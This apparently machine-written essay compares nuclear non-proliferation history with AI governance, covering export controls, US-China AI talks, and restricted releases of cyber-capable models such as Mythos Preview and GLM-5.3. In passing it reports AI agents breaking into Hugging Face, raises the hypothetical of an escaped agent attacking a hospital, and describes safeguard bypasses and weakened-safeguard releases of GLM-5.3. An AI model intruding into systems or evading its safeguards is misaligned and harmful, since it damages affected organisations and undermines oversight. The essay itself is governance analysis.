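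Each side wanted the other to move first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and stop its bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before anyone could check what Soviet physicists were doing. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that the Soviet government saw Baruch's plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. Another, by Zaidi and Dafoe, also attributes the failure to agree to Cold War tensions, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics.

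Fairer terms might not have saved the plan. Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risk at Longview Philanthropy, quotes Gromyko's later recollections in the magazine Asterisk. Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his either.

### The 1946 Act and Britain's bomb

While Baruch was negotiating, Congress passed a law suited to a lasting American monopoly. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, cut off the exchange of atomic information with other countries, including Britain. The British had merged their bomb project with the American one in 1943 under a secret agreement, and Roosevelt had promised Churchill in 1944 that cooperation would continue after the war. Most members of Congress did not know about either commitment.

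Britain decided to build its own bomb five months after the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 became law, and tested one in 1952. The Act probably made the British bomb slower and more expensive to build, but it also strengthened the case for an independent bomb, because the government could no longer count on American help. British scientists had already worked at Los Alamos, and Congress could not take back what they had learned there.

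Congress reversed itself in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb. The amended law allowed the American government to share nuclear weapon designs, but only with allies that had already made substantial progress in building such weapons on their own, which in practice meant Britain.

### Atoms for Peace and the inspectors

By the end of 1953, the Soviet Union and Britain had atomic bombs. That December, President Eisenhower proposed that countries with uranium and plutonium give some to an international agency, which would make it available for peaceful uses. *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (Colgan and Miller, 2019) describes how the two superpowers abandoned secrecy in the 1950s and began sharing nuclear technology with countries such as France and China. The superpowers then worked together to set up the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA),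 which opened in 1957 and places safeguards on nuclear assistance.

The IAEA has to both promote and control nuclear technology. Law and Ho (2023), in *Can a dual mandate be a model*, consider this combination as a precedent for AI. The two tasks partly conflict, since engineers who learn to run a research reactor gain skills useful for making a bomb. Robichaud writes that Atoms for Peace sped up the spread of plants able to make bomb fuel. But suppliers could ask for inspections in return for reactors, whereas under the 1946 Act the United States had nothing to trade.

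Under the basic system of nuclear safeguards, a government declares its nuclear material, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency count it, take samples, and install seals and cameras. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for one bomb. For plutonium that is ready to use, it aims to detect a theft or diversion within about a month, because turning the material into a weapon takes weeks and a warning is useful only before the weapon is finished. If model weights were stolen, there would be hardly any time to detect the theft before they could be used.

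The International Atomic Energy Agency cannot punish violations itself, so it reports them to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). Thirteen of the 35 seats on the agency's board go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the other members elect the rest. This gives the states with the most to lose from inspections a large say in how the agency runs them.

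### The treaty of 1968

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, is an exchange between countries with nuclear weapons and countries without them. Those without them promise not to acquire any and to accept IAEA inspections. The five that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons but must not help others get them. Every member has a right to peaceful nuclear technology. The treaty also commits its members to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, but sets no deadline.

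The treaty differs from the Baruch Plan mainly in its cut-off date. It did not ask states that already had the bomb to give it up, and it tried to keep the number of such states at five. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues think the treaty became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other and both saw an interest in preventing further spread. In 1946, when the Baruch Plan was proposed, only the United States had the bomb, and the Soviet Union badly wanted one.

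The treaty was weak at first. France and China did not join until 1992, and Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa initially stayed out too. A member can withdraw with three months' notice. The promise to disarm had little visible effect for decades, and Robichaud notes that the superpowers still had 57,000 nuclear weapons aimed at each other when the Cold War ended.

### India's test and the suppliers' group

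India, which had never signed the NPT, exploded a nuclear device in May 1974. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s, with heavy water from the United States. India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, and it maintained that the explosion was peaceful.

The countries that exported nuclear equipment responded by tightening their own rules. In 1974 they agreed on a list of items to be sold only under IAEA safeguards. They also began private meetings in London that became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its first members included the Soviet Union and France, which was still outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The group's guidelines are voluntary, but members write them into national law. Under American pressure, France dropped plans to sell plutonium separation plants to South Korea and Pakistan. Pakistan still got the bomb, using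 centrifuges based on designs that Khan had copied in the Netherlands.

In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the rule that a buyer must open all its nuclear activities to inspection. The exemption gave India access to civil nuclear trade while letting it keep its nuclear weapons. Like the 1967 cut-off date in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it was a concession to a country that others could no longer stop from acquiring those weapons.

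### The record of restraint and its failures

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. According to Asterisk, he relied on a secret study from his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, which named eight countries that might acquire them by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. Two of the eight had the bomb by 1973, and four in all have built one. Today nine countries have nuclear weapons, and about two dozen more keep some ability to make them.

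Some countries gave up nuclear weapons. South Africa dismantled its six bombs. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine surrendered the Soviet weapons on their soil in return for economic help and security assurances. Russia was among the countries that gave Ukraine those assurances, and its later invasions have presumably made other governments less willing to accept such a trade.

The failures mostly involved countries that had joined the treaty. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited the sites it had declared, and the full extent became clear only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then wrote the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access but applies only to the roughly 140 states that have accepted it. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

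An opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. In a 2015 deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program and extensive inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its sanctions, even though the IAEA had verified that Iran was complying. Iran then gradually stopped complying. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

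### Why most countries stopped

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2015 that the superpowers colluded to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Each had seen a nuclear ally escape its control. France tested a bomb in 1960 and left NATO's military command in 1966. China received Soviet nuclear help until 1959, then became Moscow's enemy. A superpower acting alone has trouble preventing this, because an ally that it threatens can turn to the other superpower. The ally loses that option if both superpowers refuse to help newcomers and each disciplines its own allies.

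Coercion takes a lot of resources, so the superpowers also needed most countries to comply willingly. Suppose 40 countries could build a bomb and the superpowers can coerce only five. The system holds if the other 35 are satisfied with civil technology and the knowledge that their neighbours have also signed. If only 30 are satisfied, the superpowers cannot stop all of the remaining ten, and the neighbours of those ten may change their minds too. Verdier reaches a related conclusion from local rivalries in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*. Two neighbours may both prefer that neither has the bomb, but each fears being the only one without it. Verdier shows that the superpowers can deal with many such pairs through a mix of threats and bribes.

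The three main rival explanations are that American and Soviet protection made a national bomb unnecessary, that governments chose restraint for domestic reasons, and that most countries could not get the materials.

| Explanation | A case that fits | A case that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Superpower collusion | In 1977 the Soviet government warned the Americans of a South African test site, and pressure from both sides stopped the test | The United States tolerated Israel's bomb |
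| Alliance guarantees | South Korea halted its programme in the 1970s when the United States threatened to reconsider the alliance | Britain and France built bombs inside NATO |
| Domestic choice | Argentina and Brazil opened their programmes to each other after military rule ended | Taiwan stopped under American pressure |
| Scarce materials | Libya never got an enrichment plant working | Japan has more than eight tonnes of separated plutonium at home, enough for about a thousand bombs, and has built none |

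Collusion best explains why the two superpowers, though enemies, wrote the treaty together and both joined the suppliers' group, but it is weaker at explaining which countries wanted a bomb. Robichaud thinks the great majority weighed the costs and benefits and decided against one, and the superpowers could not have coerced dozens of determined governments. But a government's choice also depends on what it expects its neighbours and protectors to do, so a few dozen cases are not enough to separate these explanations cleanly.

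Historians also disagree about why the superpowers colluded. In a discussion published by the security studies forum ISSF, the historian Leopoldo Nuti says that Coe and Vaynman neglect the wider context, and he gives more weight to Soviet fears of a nuclear-armed West Germany and to the Soviet Union's gradual rise to nuclear parity with the United States. The collusion was fragile. In the 1980s, the American government kept sending Pakistan aid despite its nuclear programme, because it needed Pakistani help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan.

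Cooperation among the nuclear powers is weaker today. The Quincy Institute's January 2026 brief, *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, warns that competition among the United States, China and Russia is eroding the whole non-proliferation system. The three countries' presidents held their first joint meeting on 19 November 2026. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reports in *APEC Summit* (2026) that they pledged to discuss reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes the result as an agreement to keep talking.

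### From CoCom to Wassenaar

Export controls worked better when the countries applying them feared the same enemy. In 1949 the United States and its European allies set up a committee called CoCom to keep military and advanced industrial goods from the Soviet bloc. It had no treaty, met in private in Paris, and eventually had 17 members, including Japan. A member needed the consent of all the others to sell any of the most sensitive items to the Soviet bloc.

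Members still cheated. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet navy the machine tools and controls to make quieter submarine propellers. The United States punished both firms after the sale came to light in 1987, and Japan tightened its laws. American officials could press hard because Japan and Norway depended on the United States for protection from the Soviet Union.

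CoCom closed in March 1994 because its target no longer existed. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996, with Russia among the founders, and now has 42 members. They agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, but each government decides for itself what to sell and to whom. A member that refuses a sale tells the others, but any of them may still approve the same sale.

Since this change, one member can no longer stop another's sale, as it could in CoCom, but it can still stop a new control. CoCom also needed unanimity to change its lists, but its members agreed about which countries they wanted to keep the technology from. Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has blocked updates to Wassenaar's lists. When the United States wanted to restrict exports of chipmaking machines to China, it negotiated directly with the Netherlands and Japan. A small group of suppliers can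 act quickly this way, but it cannot bind countries outside the group.

### Three kinds of regime for AI

In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (2024), Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager compare three ways of governing AI with military uses. One is non-proliferation combined with norms about use, as with nuclear weapons. The states with the most capable AI would keep it, prevent others from getting it and accept limits on how they use it. President Biden and Xi Jinping already agreed on one such limit in November 2024, that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager consider non-proliferation with norms about use the only multilateral option with a strong historical precedent, but warn that it may work less well for AI than it has for nuclear weapons.

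Another option is verified limits on what everyone, including the leaders, may develop. This would address more of the risks, but Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager find no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. When the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, for instance, it had thousands of nuclear weapons. They also think the problems of verifying limits on advanced AI may have no technical solution.

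The remaining option is an international monopoly, which revives the idea behind the Acheson-Lilienthal plan. One joint project would build the most advanced AI, and no one else would. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager expect this to need less invasive monitoring, presumably because inspectors would only have to find large projects outside the monopoly, not judge their purpose. Governments would lose some sovereignty, and those in the lead would give up more than the others. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is too soon to say which of the three options is most feasible.

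The first option, non-proliferation, looks the most likely because it is the only one that lets the United States and China keep what they already have. Its weakness is that the NPT's founders could refuse to share their bombs, whereas Chinese developers publish model weights every few months. Non-proliferation for AI would require China to stop releasing the weights of dangerous models.

Wasil and colleagues examined five agreements on dual-use technology to see what helps them to work.

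| Agreement | How members check compliance | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | Inspections, with reports to the Security Council | Iran's secret programme |
| START treaties on American and Russian nuclear arsenals | On-site inspections, satellites and data exchanges | Russia halted inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Routine and short-notice inspections | Syria used chemical weapons as a member |
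| Wassenaar Arrangement | Members share information | Russia's alleged blocking of updates |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No formal inspections | The Soviet Union's secret weapons programme |

Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification is essential. They contrast the nuclear and chemical agencies, which have inspection powers, with the biological convention, which has none and did not detect a large Soviet programme. The comparison supports their conclusion, but every agreement in the table had a serious failure, with or without inspectors. Defectors exposed the Soviet programme, and an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's nuclear programme. An AI agreement would probably need both inspectors and protection for employees who report violations.

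Inspections can also expose secrets that have nothing to do with a violation. The United States rejected one proposal for checking biological research because it was concerned about companies' proprietary information. AI companies would have a similar objection, and a stronger one if the inspectors came from a country whose companies were trying to copy their models.

The nuclear and chemical agencies help members with peaceful technology, which gives governments a reason to join. Agreements also have to cover inventions that their negotiators did not foresee. The IAEA did not start looking properly for undeclared sites until the 1990s. If an AI agreement took 20 years to close a comparable gap, it would be useless for most of that time.

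### Whether chips can take the place of uranium

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium or plutonium. It describes the non-proliferation system as essentially an export cartel, which needs something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere. Computing power is the closest equivalent, but smuggling, Chinese chipmaking and better methods all weaken control over it. The article adds that even an old, crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more useful gradually as it improves. It recommends standards bodies like the one for civil aviation.

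Chips can partly serve the role in controlling AI that uranium serves in controlling nuclear weapons. With uranium, the obstacle was the enrichment plant, since natural uranium was not scarce, as Groves discovered too late. For AI, the equivalent obstacle is making the best chips, which depends heavily on TSMC in Taiwan and on machines from ASML. Robichaud likewise sees computing power as the most likely limiting input, since inspectors can locate and observe large data centres, though he adds that it is hard to tell whether anyone is using them for harm. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", a proposal Hatz describes, copies the NPT's exchange. Members would regulate their most capable AI at home, share the benefits widely and jointly withhold essential inputs from countries that stayed outside.

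The substitution works only for training, because running a model takes few chips. An AI agreement based on chips could therefore limit how many actors can create dangerous models, but not how many can use one that has leaked. Standards like those for aviation work for airlines and AI companies that want to operate safely, but they don't stop someone who means to cause harm.

### The closing window

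Controls on chips may become unworkable if governments wait too long. Peter Barnett works at MIRI, a research institute that has published plans for halting dangerous AI development. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided that they had to. He assumes an agreement with five main parts:

- Nobody may train a model with more than a set amount of computing.
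- Governments move all but small groups of AI chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor.
- They track new chips from the factory, so that none go anywhere else.
- They restrict research that would make the limit ineffective.
- Each country can check that the others are complying.

People could continue to use existing models under this agreement, provided those models were not catastrophically dangerous.

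Hardware is the part most affected by delay. Most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, but the number of chips elsewhere is growing quickly. A rival cares whether the chips inspectors have missed are enough for a dangerous training run, not what share inspectors have found. Barnett says training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Smugglers may have taken more than that into China in 2024 alone, which would be enough if somebody could use them together. Smuggled chips are especially hard to find later because they leave few records.

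Better training methods make inspection harder by reducing the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model. If such a model takes 10,000 chips to train today, it would take 100 after about four years at the slowest rate of improvement Barnett cites (threefold a year), and after little more than a year at the fastest (60-fold). Inspectors would then have to find clusters a hundredth of the size. Advances in training a model across many separate sites would also mean that inspectors had to look for smaller clusters.

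The window closes completely for a particular model once it exists. Developers make many copies of the weights during training, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted. Inspectors would then have to watch every group of chips able to run the model, and such a group may contain only a few chips.

He lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He judges five almost impossible to reverse, including better algorithms and the release of a dangerous model, and six difficult to reverse, including untracked hardware. The other four, such as a government's refusal to accept inspections, are reversible in his view. He points to the START treaties, which gave American and Soviet inspectors intrusive access to each other's nuclear sites despite deep mistrust.

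Agreement would also become harder as more countries gained the technology. If two governments each have a 90% chance of accepting a deal, and decide independently, both accept 81% of the time. Ten such governments would all accept only 35% of the time. Today the United States and China could plausibly agree first and then bring in their allies, as the superpowers did with the NPT.

Barnett makes a strong case for what governments should do but a weak one for when they should do it. He acknowledges that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and concludes that governments should act early. But the same reasoning would have supported acting in 2020 and will still support it in 2030, so a government cannot use it to decide how much to spend or give up this year. His cheaper proposals, such as finding existing stockpiles and building location trackers into new chips, are worthwhile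 even if governments have more time than he fears.

Barnett wants governments to limit direct sales of chips to small buyers and encourage those buyers to rent computing power instead, which keeps the hardware in large data centres that inspectors can find. This conflicts with current American policy. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). These rules give China another reason to build up its own chips in places that no foreign inspector can visit.

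### The American-Chinese channel

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk about AI but have not agreed to a treaty. After Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a separate channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Neither announcement restricts what anyone may build, sell or release.

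The governments did not specify when the channel would open, which incidents it would cover or what information they would share, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested incidents it is likely to cover. The consultant Paul Triolo thinks one trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other systems in either country, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack shutting down a hospital.

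Triolo adds that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on when an incident is serious enough to tell each other about. Without such reporting, an American official might learn about an escaped agent from the Chinese hospital it had attacked. A government may also hesitate to send a warning that reveals what its best models can do.

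On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, it was still unclear who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

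Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, says Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control. The next day Trump told reporters that they had agreed on "joint guardrails". This was a notable change for Trump, who had argued that regulation would help China. But KJZZ reports that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. It is also unclear whether officials held the dialogue round due by November. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December.

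Starting this way has a nuclear precedent. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, five years before the NPT, and agreed in 1971 to notify each other of nuclear accidents. But the hotline did not cause the treaty, and the superpowers had by then accepted that neither could disarm the other. Chris McGuire, a former American security official quoted by VOA, thinks the September results may be about the most the US-China relationship allows, since China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

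The channel also deals with accidents, while the NPT dealt with the spread of nuclear weapons. If Coe and Vaynman are right about the nuclear case, the sign to look for is each government beginning to restrain its own side. China would have to stop its developers from publishing weights that criminals could use, and the United States would have to offer something in return, possibly access to chips. Neither government has announced such a step.

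## Using the time before a capability spreads

Governments may need years to agree on rules for AI, but followers have recently caught up within months. Defenders can use those months to repair whatever the new capability would help people attack. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* calls this period the adaptation buffer, which lasts from when a dangerous capability appears in the most advanced models until it becomes widely available.

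Toner argues that because training the best model gets more expensive every year, a government can follow the progress of the best AI by watching the few developers with the largest data centres. Stopping beginners from attacking a power grid is harder, because falling costs keep bringing the same ability within reach of more people. Toner says that what once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later.

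She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear bomb kept falling. Inspectors would at first watch enrichment plants, but eventually they would watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

Toner is replying to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely. She doesn't object to temporary delays, and thinks it is useful for companies to keep their newest models private for a while, but she argues that the delay does little good unless somebody uses it. Governments can also gain more time to prepare by forecasting a capability before it arrives. For example, some companies run trials to see how much their models help people make biological weapons, and the results can give health agencies early warning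 before any model is dangerous.

Toner thinks that always having a better model than the attackers would only partly remove defenders' need for special preparation. The better model may find a flaw and write the fix, but a hospital still has to install the fix, perhaps on equipment it cannot easily switch off.

### How long preparation takes

To prepare software, somebody has to recognise the capability, give defenders access to it, find the weaknesses, write the fixes and install them. Preparation succeeds only if all five steps are finished before the capability spreads.

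The next table gives an example. The times are assumptions, counted from the day the leading developer finishes its model.

| Stage | Assumed time | Day on which it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the capability | 20 days | 20 |
| Give defenders access | 15 days | 35 |
| Find the weaknesses | 30 days | 65 |
| Check the findings and write the fixes | 30 days | 95 |
| Install the fixes | Half of the remaining machines every 30 days | No fixed end |

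Installation has no fixed end because some owners update at once and others hardly ever do. If an equivalent open-weight model appears after L days, and L is at least 95, the share of machines still exposed is

2^(−(L − 95)/30).

AISI estimates that the lag is between four and seven months. If it is four months (122 days), 54% of the machines are still exposed when the open model arrives. If it is seven months (213 days), 7% are. If the lag were three months, the open model would arrive before anybody had installed anything.

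In this example, each extra 30 days of lag halves the share of machines still exposed, and so does each 30 days that defenders save in the earlier stages. A government that cannot delay a foreign developer may still get the same benefit by helping its own software companies check and repair flaws faster.

The example assumes that people can check and fix every flaw in the time allowed. If a model finds flaws faster than people can fix them, some may remain unfixed for many months. The example also assumes that the lag is known in advance. Toner warns that somebody could discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without notice.

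### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic had little warning of what Claude Mythos Preview could do. A month before announcing it, Anthropic had written that its previous best model, Opus 4.6, was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, using flaws it had found in the Firefox browser. When Anthropic repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview produced a working exploit 181 times.

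Outside evidence supports the claim that this was a large jump. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks and puts Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend. A forecast from earlier models would have put this level of skill in about November 2026 rather than April.

On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not release Mythos Preview to the public. Instead, it gave the model to a group of defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

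According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of a video program's code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The maintainers have fixed both.

The software developer Simon Willison, who does not work for Anthropic, found the restriction justified on the day it was announced, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). His independence matters because a company that announces its product is too dangerous to sell is also advertising it, so some scepticism was reasonable.

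### Flaws found and flaws fixed

According to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners quickly found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries much of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 flaws of all kinds, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

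Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and its most useful published figures are about these scans. The table shows how far work on the serious flaws had progressed by 22 May.

| High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source projects | Number |
|---|---|
| Estimated by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and of high or critical severity | 1,094 |
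| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |
| Installed by users | Not given |

About nine in ten of the model's reports that were checked described real flaws. But maintainers had fixed only 14% of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Many maintainers are volunteers, and they were already receiving large numbers of poor AI-written reports. Some asked Anthropic to slow down.

Anthropic gives two other reasonable explanations for the low number. It was still early in the 90 days that people who find flaws customarily wait before publishing them, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. But Anthropic's average of two weeks to fix a serious flaw is probably too low. Since 455 of the 530 were still unfixed, the average presumably covers only those that maintainers fixed quickly.

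If the unchecked flaws are serious as often as the checked ones, the scans had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Anthropic had reported 530 by 45 days after the launch, which is at most about 12 a day because reporting began before the launch. Even at that rate, reporting all 3,900 would take about 11 months. Mythos Preview had sped up finding flaws, and that was no longer the slowest stage. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* accordingly says the company will shift its support from finding flaws towards disclosing them, fixing them and getting the fixes installed.

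Companies can patch their own code faster than open-source projects can, because an open-source fix usually has to go through a volunteer. Anthropic says customers of Claude Security, a tool built on its publicly available models, patched over 2,100 flaws in the tool's first three weeks. The tool used a weaker model than Mythos Preview, which suggests that many of these repairs did not depend on access to Mythos Preview.

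It is hard to say how much safer these repairs made anyone. A serious attack often needs several flaws in a row, which helps defenders. If an attack needs three, and defenders have a 50% chance of having fixed each one, only one such attack in eight still works. But attackers can usually choose among many routes. If ten separate routes each need a single flaw, and defenders have a 90% chance of having closed each route, there is a 65% chance that at least one is open.

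Anthropic's update doesn't include the number of devices with the fixes installed, which would be the best measure of success. Browsers like Firefox update themselves, so most of Mozilla's 271 fixes probably reached users quickly, but fixes to the software inside a router or a hospital scanner may take years to be installed.

OpenAI has a comparable programme called Daybreak. The company said in September it planned to use Daybreak to widen access to GPT-6 Astra and loosen the model's restrictions on cyber work. This plan is about access, so it doesn't show how many flaws the programme's members have fixed.

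### The release of GLM-5.3

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 129 days after Anthropic launched Project Glasswing. In a statement quoted by TraeAI, the company acknowledged "clear dual-use risks" and said selected security partners would evaluate the model during the two weeks before it released the weights. It released them around 28 August, about 143 days after Glasswing began.

If a maintainer heard of a flaw in mid-April, took the full 90 days to fix it and then waited 45 days for users to update, they would have finished just in time. A flaw found in May and handled at the same pace would still have been unpatched on many machines by then. Some partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement, so the real head start was a little longer.

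Zhipu did not fully foresee the result either, reporting on its *GLM-5.3* page that cyber capability developed faster than it expected as it scaled up post-training. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights had been public since June, so most of the expensive work behind it had already been available to anyone for two months. This comes close to the surprise Toner warned about, although the extra training still needed Zhipu's skill and computing power.

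Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". On ExploitBench, a set of 41 known browser flaws, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The second test, an internal one, required the model to take full control of a running program. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of 100 randomly chosen tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 succeeded on none. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* gives 6% for Mythos Preview. The results show that GLM-5.3 can do something its predecessor could not, but a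 handful of successes for each model is too few to rank it against Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws. With less than an hour of human attention over a day, the model found several in a browser and combined them into an exploit that could read files on a visitor's computer. The researchers told the browser's maintainers. In another experiment, a smaller version of the model combined two publicly known flaws. This took a person 20 minutes and the model eight hours, and cost $20.40.

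The $20 experiment matters most for the last stage of preparation, when users install the fixes. Once a flaw is public, attackers know where to look, and anyone who has not installed the fix is exposed. Turning that knowledge into an attack used to require an expert. If a cheap model can now do it in one working day, users have much less time to update after a fix comes out, and each repair Glasswing produces creates a short period of extra danger for those who update slowly.

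GLM-5.3 refuses openly malicious requests, but Fasano and colleagues bypassed its safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated attempts, depending on the approach. The same approaches failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks in its tests. Kumari reported that several developers published versions with weakened safeguards within days of the release. Part of the contrast with Claude therefore comes from releasing the weights, and Zhipu could not have avoided that part by training the model more carefully.

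Anthropic has an interest in these findings. It sells closed models, competes with Zhipu and, as Tom's Hardware notes, is considering a stock market flotation. It also supported the development of ExploitBench. But CAISI, which doesn't sell models, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, and its estimate of a four-month lag is consistent with a comparison with a model from April. Zhipu's own warning is also consistent with the findings. Zhipu did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Irregular's later report, according to The Straits Times.

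Hardware requirements still limit who can run GLM-5.3, so its release does not give every criminal the equivalent of Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model has 753 billion parameters, which at one byte each would need ten chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Most amateurs could not get that hardware, but an organised criminal group could.

### Choosing the defenders

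Anthropic decided who got Mythos Preview, and its eleven launch partners are all American organisations. The choice made practical sense because when Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, everyone who installs the update benefits, wherever they live. Fifty well-chosen organisations can therefore protect billions of people.

A hospital with software that its own staff wrote ten years ago benefits much less from this project, since nobody at Microsoft or Apple will look at that software. The same is true of a foreign water company whose supplier isn't a partner. Anthropic itself refers to millions of vulnerable organisations and developers. The project also creates a commercial conflict of interest, because two launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, and their competitors had reason to resent being left out. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body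 could eventually run such projects. That would remove the conflict, but the capability could spread before the body is set up.

Restricted programmes also create secrets that need guarding. On 22 May, Anthropic knew of 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet reported to the software's maintainers. Anyone who stole that list would not need the model to find those flaws, and the broker who bought Peter Williams's exploits would presumably have paid well for it.

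Defenders outside the programme have to use models with ordinary safeguards, which can refuse legitimate work. Investigating a break-in requires analysing the intruder's code and working out what it could have done next, and these requests look very much like an attacker's. An open model on the investigator's own machines is less likely to refuse, and it keeps the evidence private. Hugging Face reportedly used one such model, GLM-5.2, in its response after OpenAI's agents broke into the company in July.

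Open models have other advantages for defence. Nobody can suspend them the way Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were suspended in June. They are also good enough for much of the work. Axios reports that Graphistry, which makes tools for investigating attacks, said GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model it would recommend to people who wanted something close to the best closed ones.

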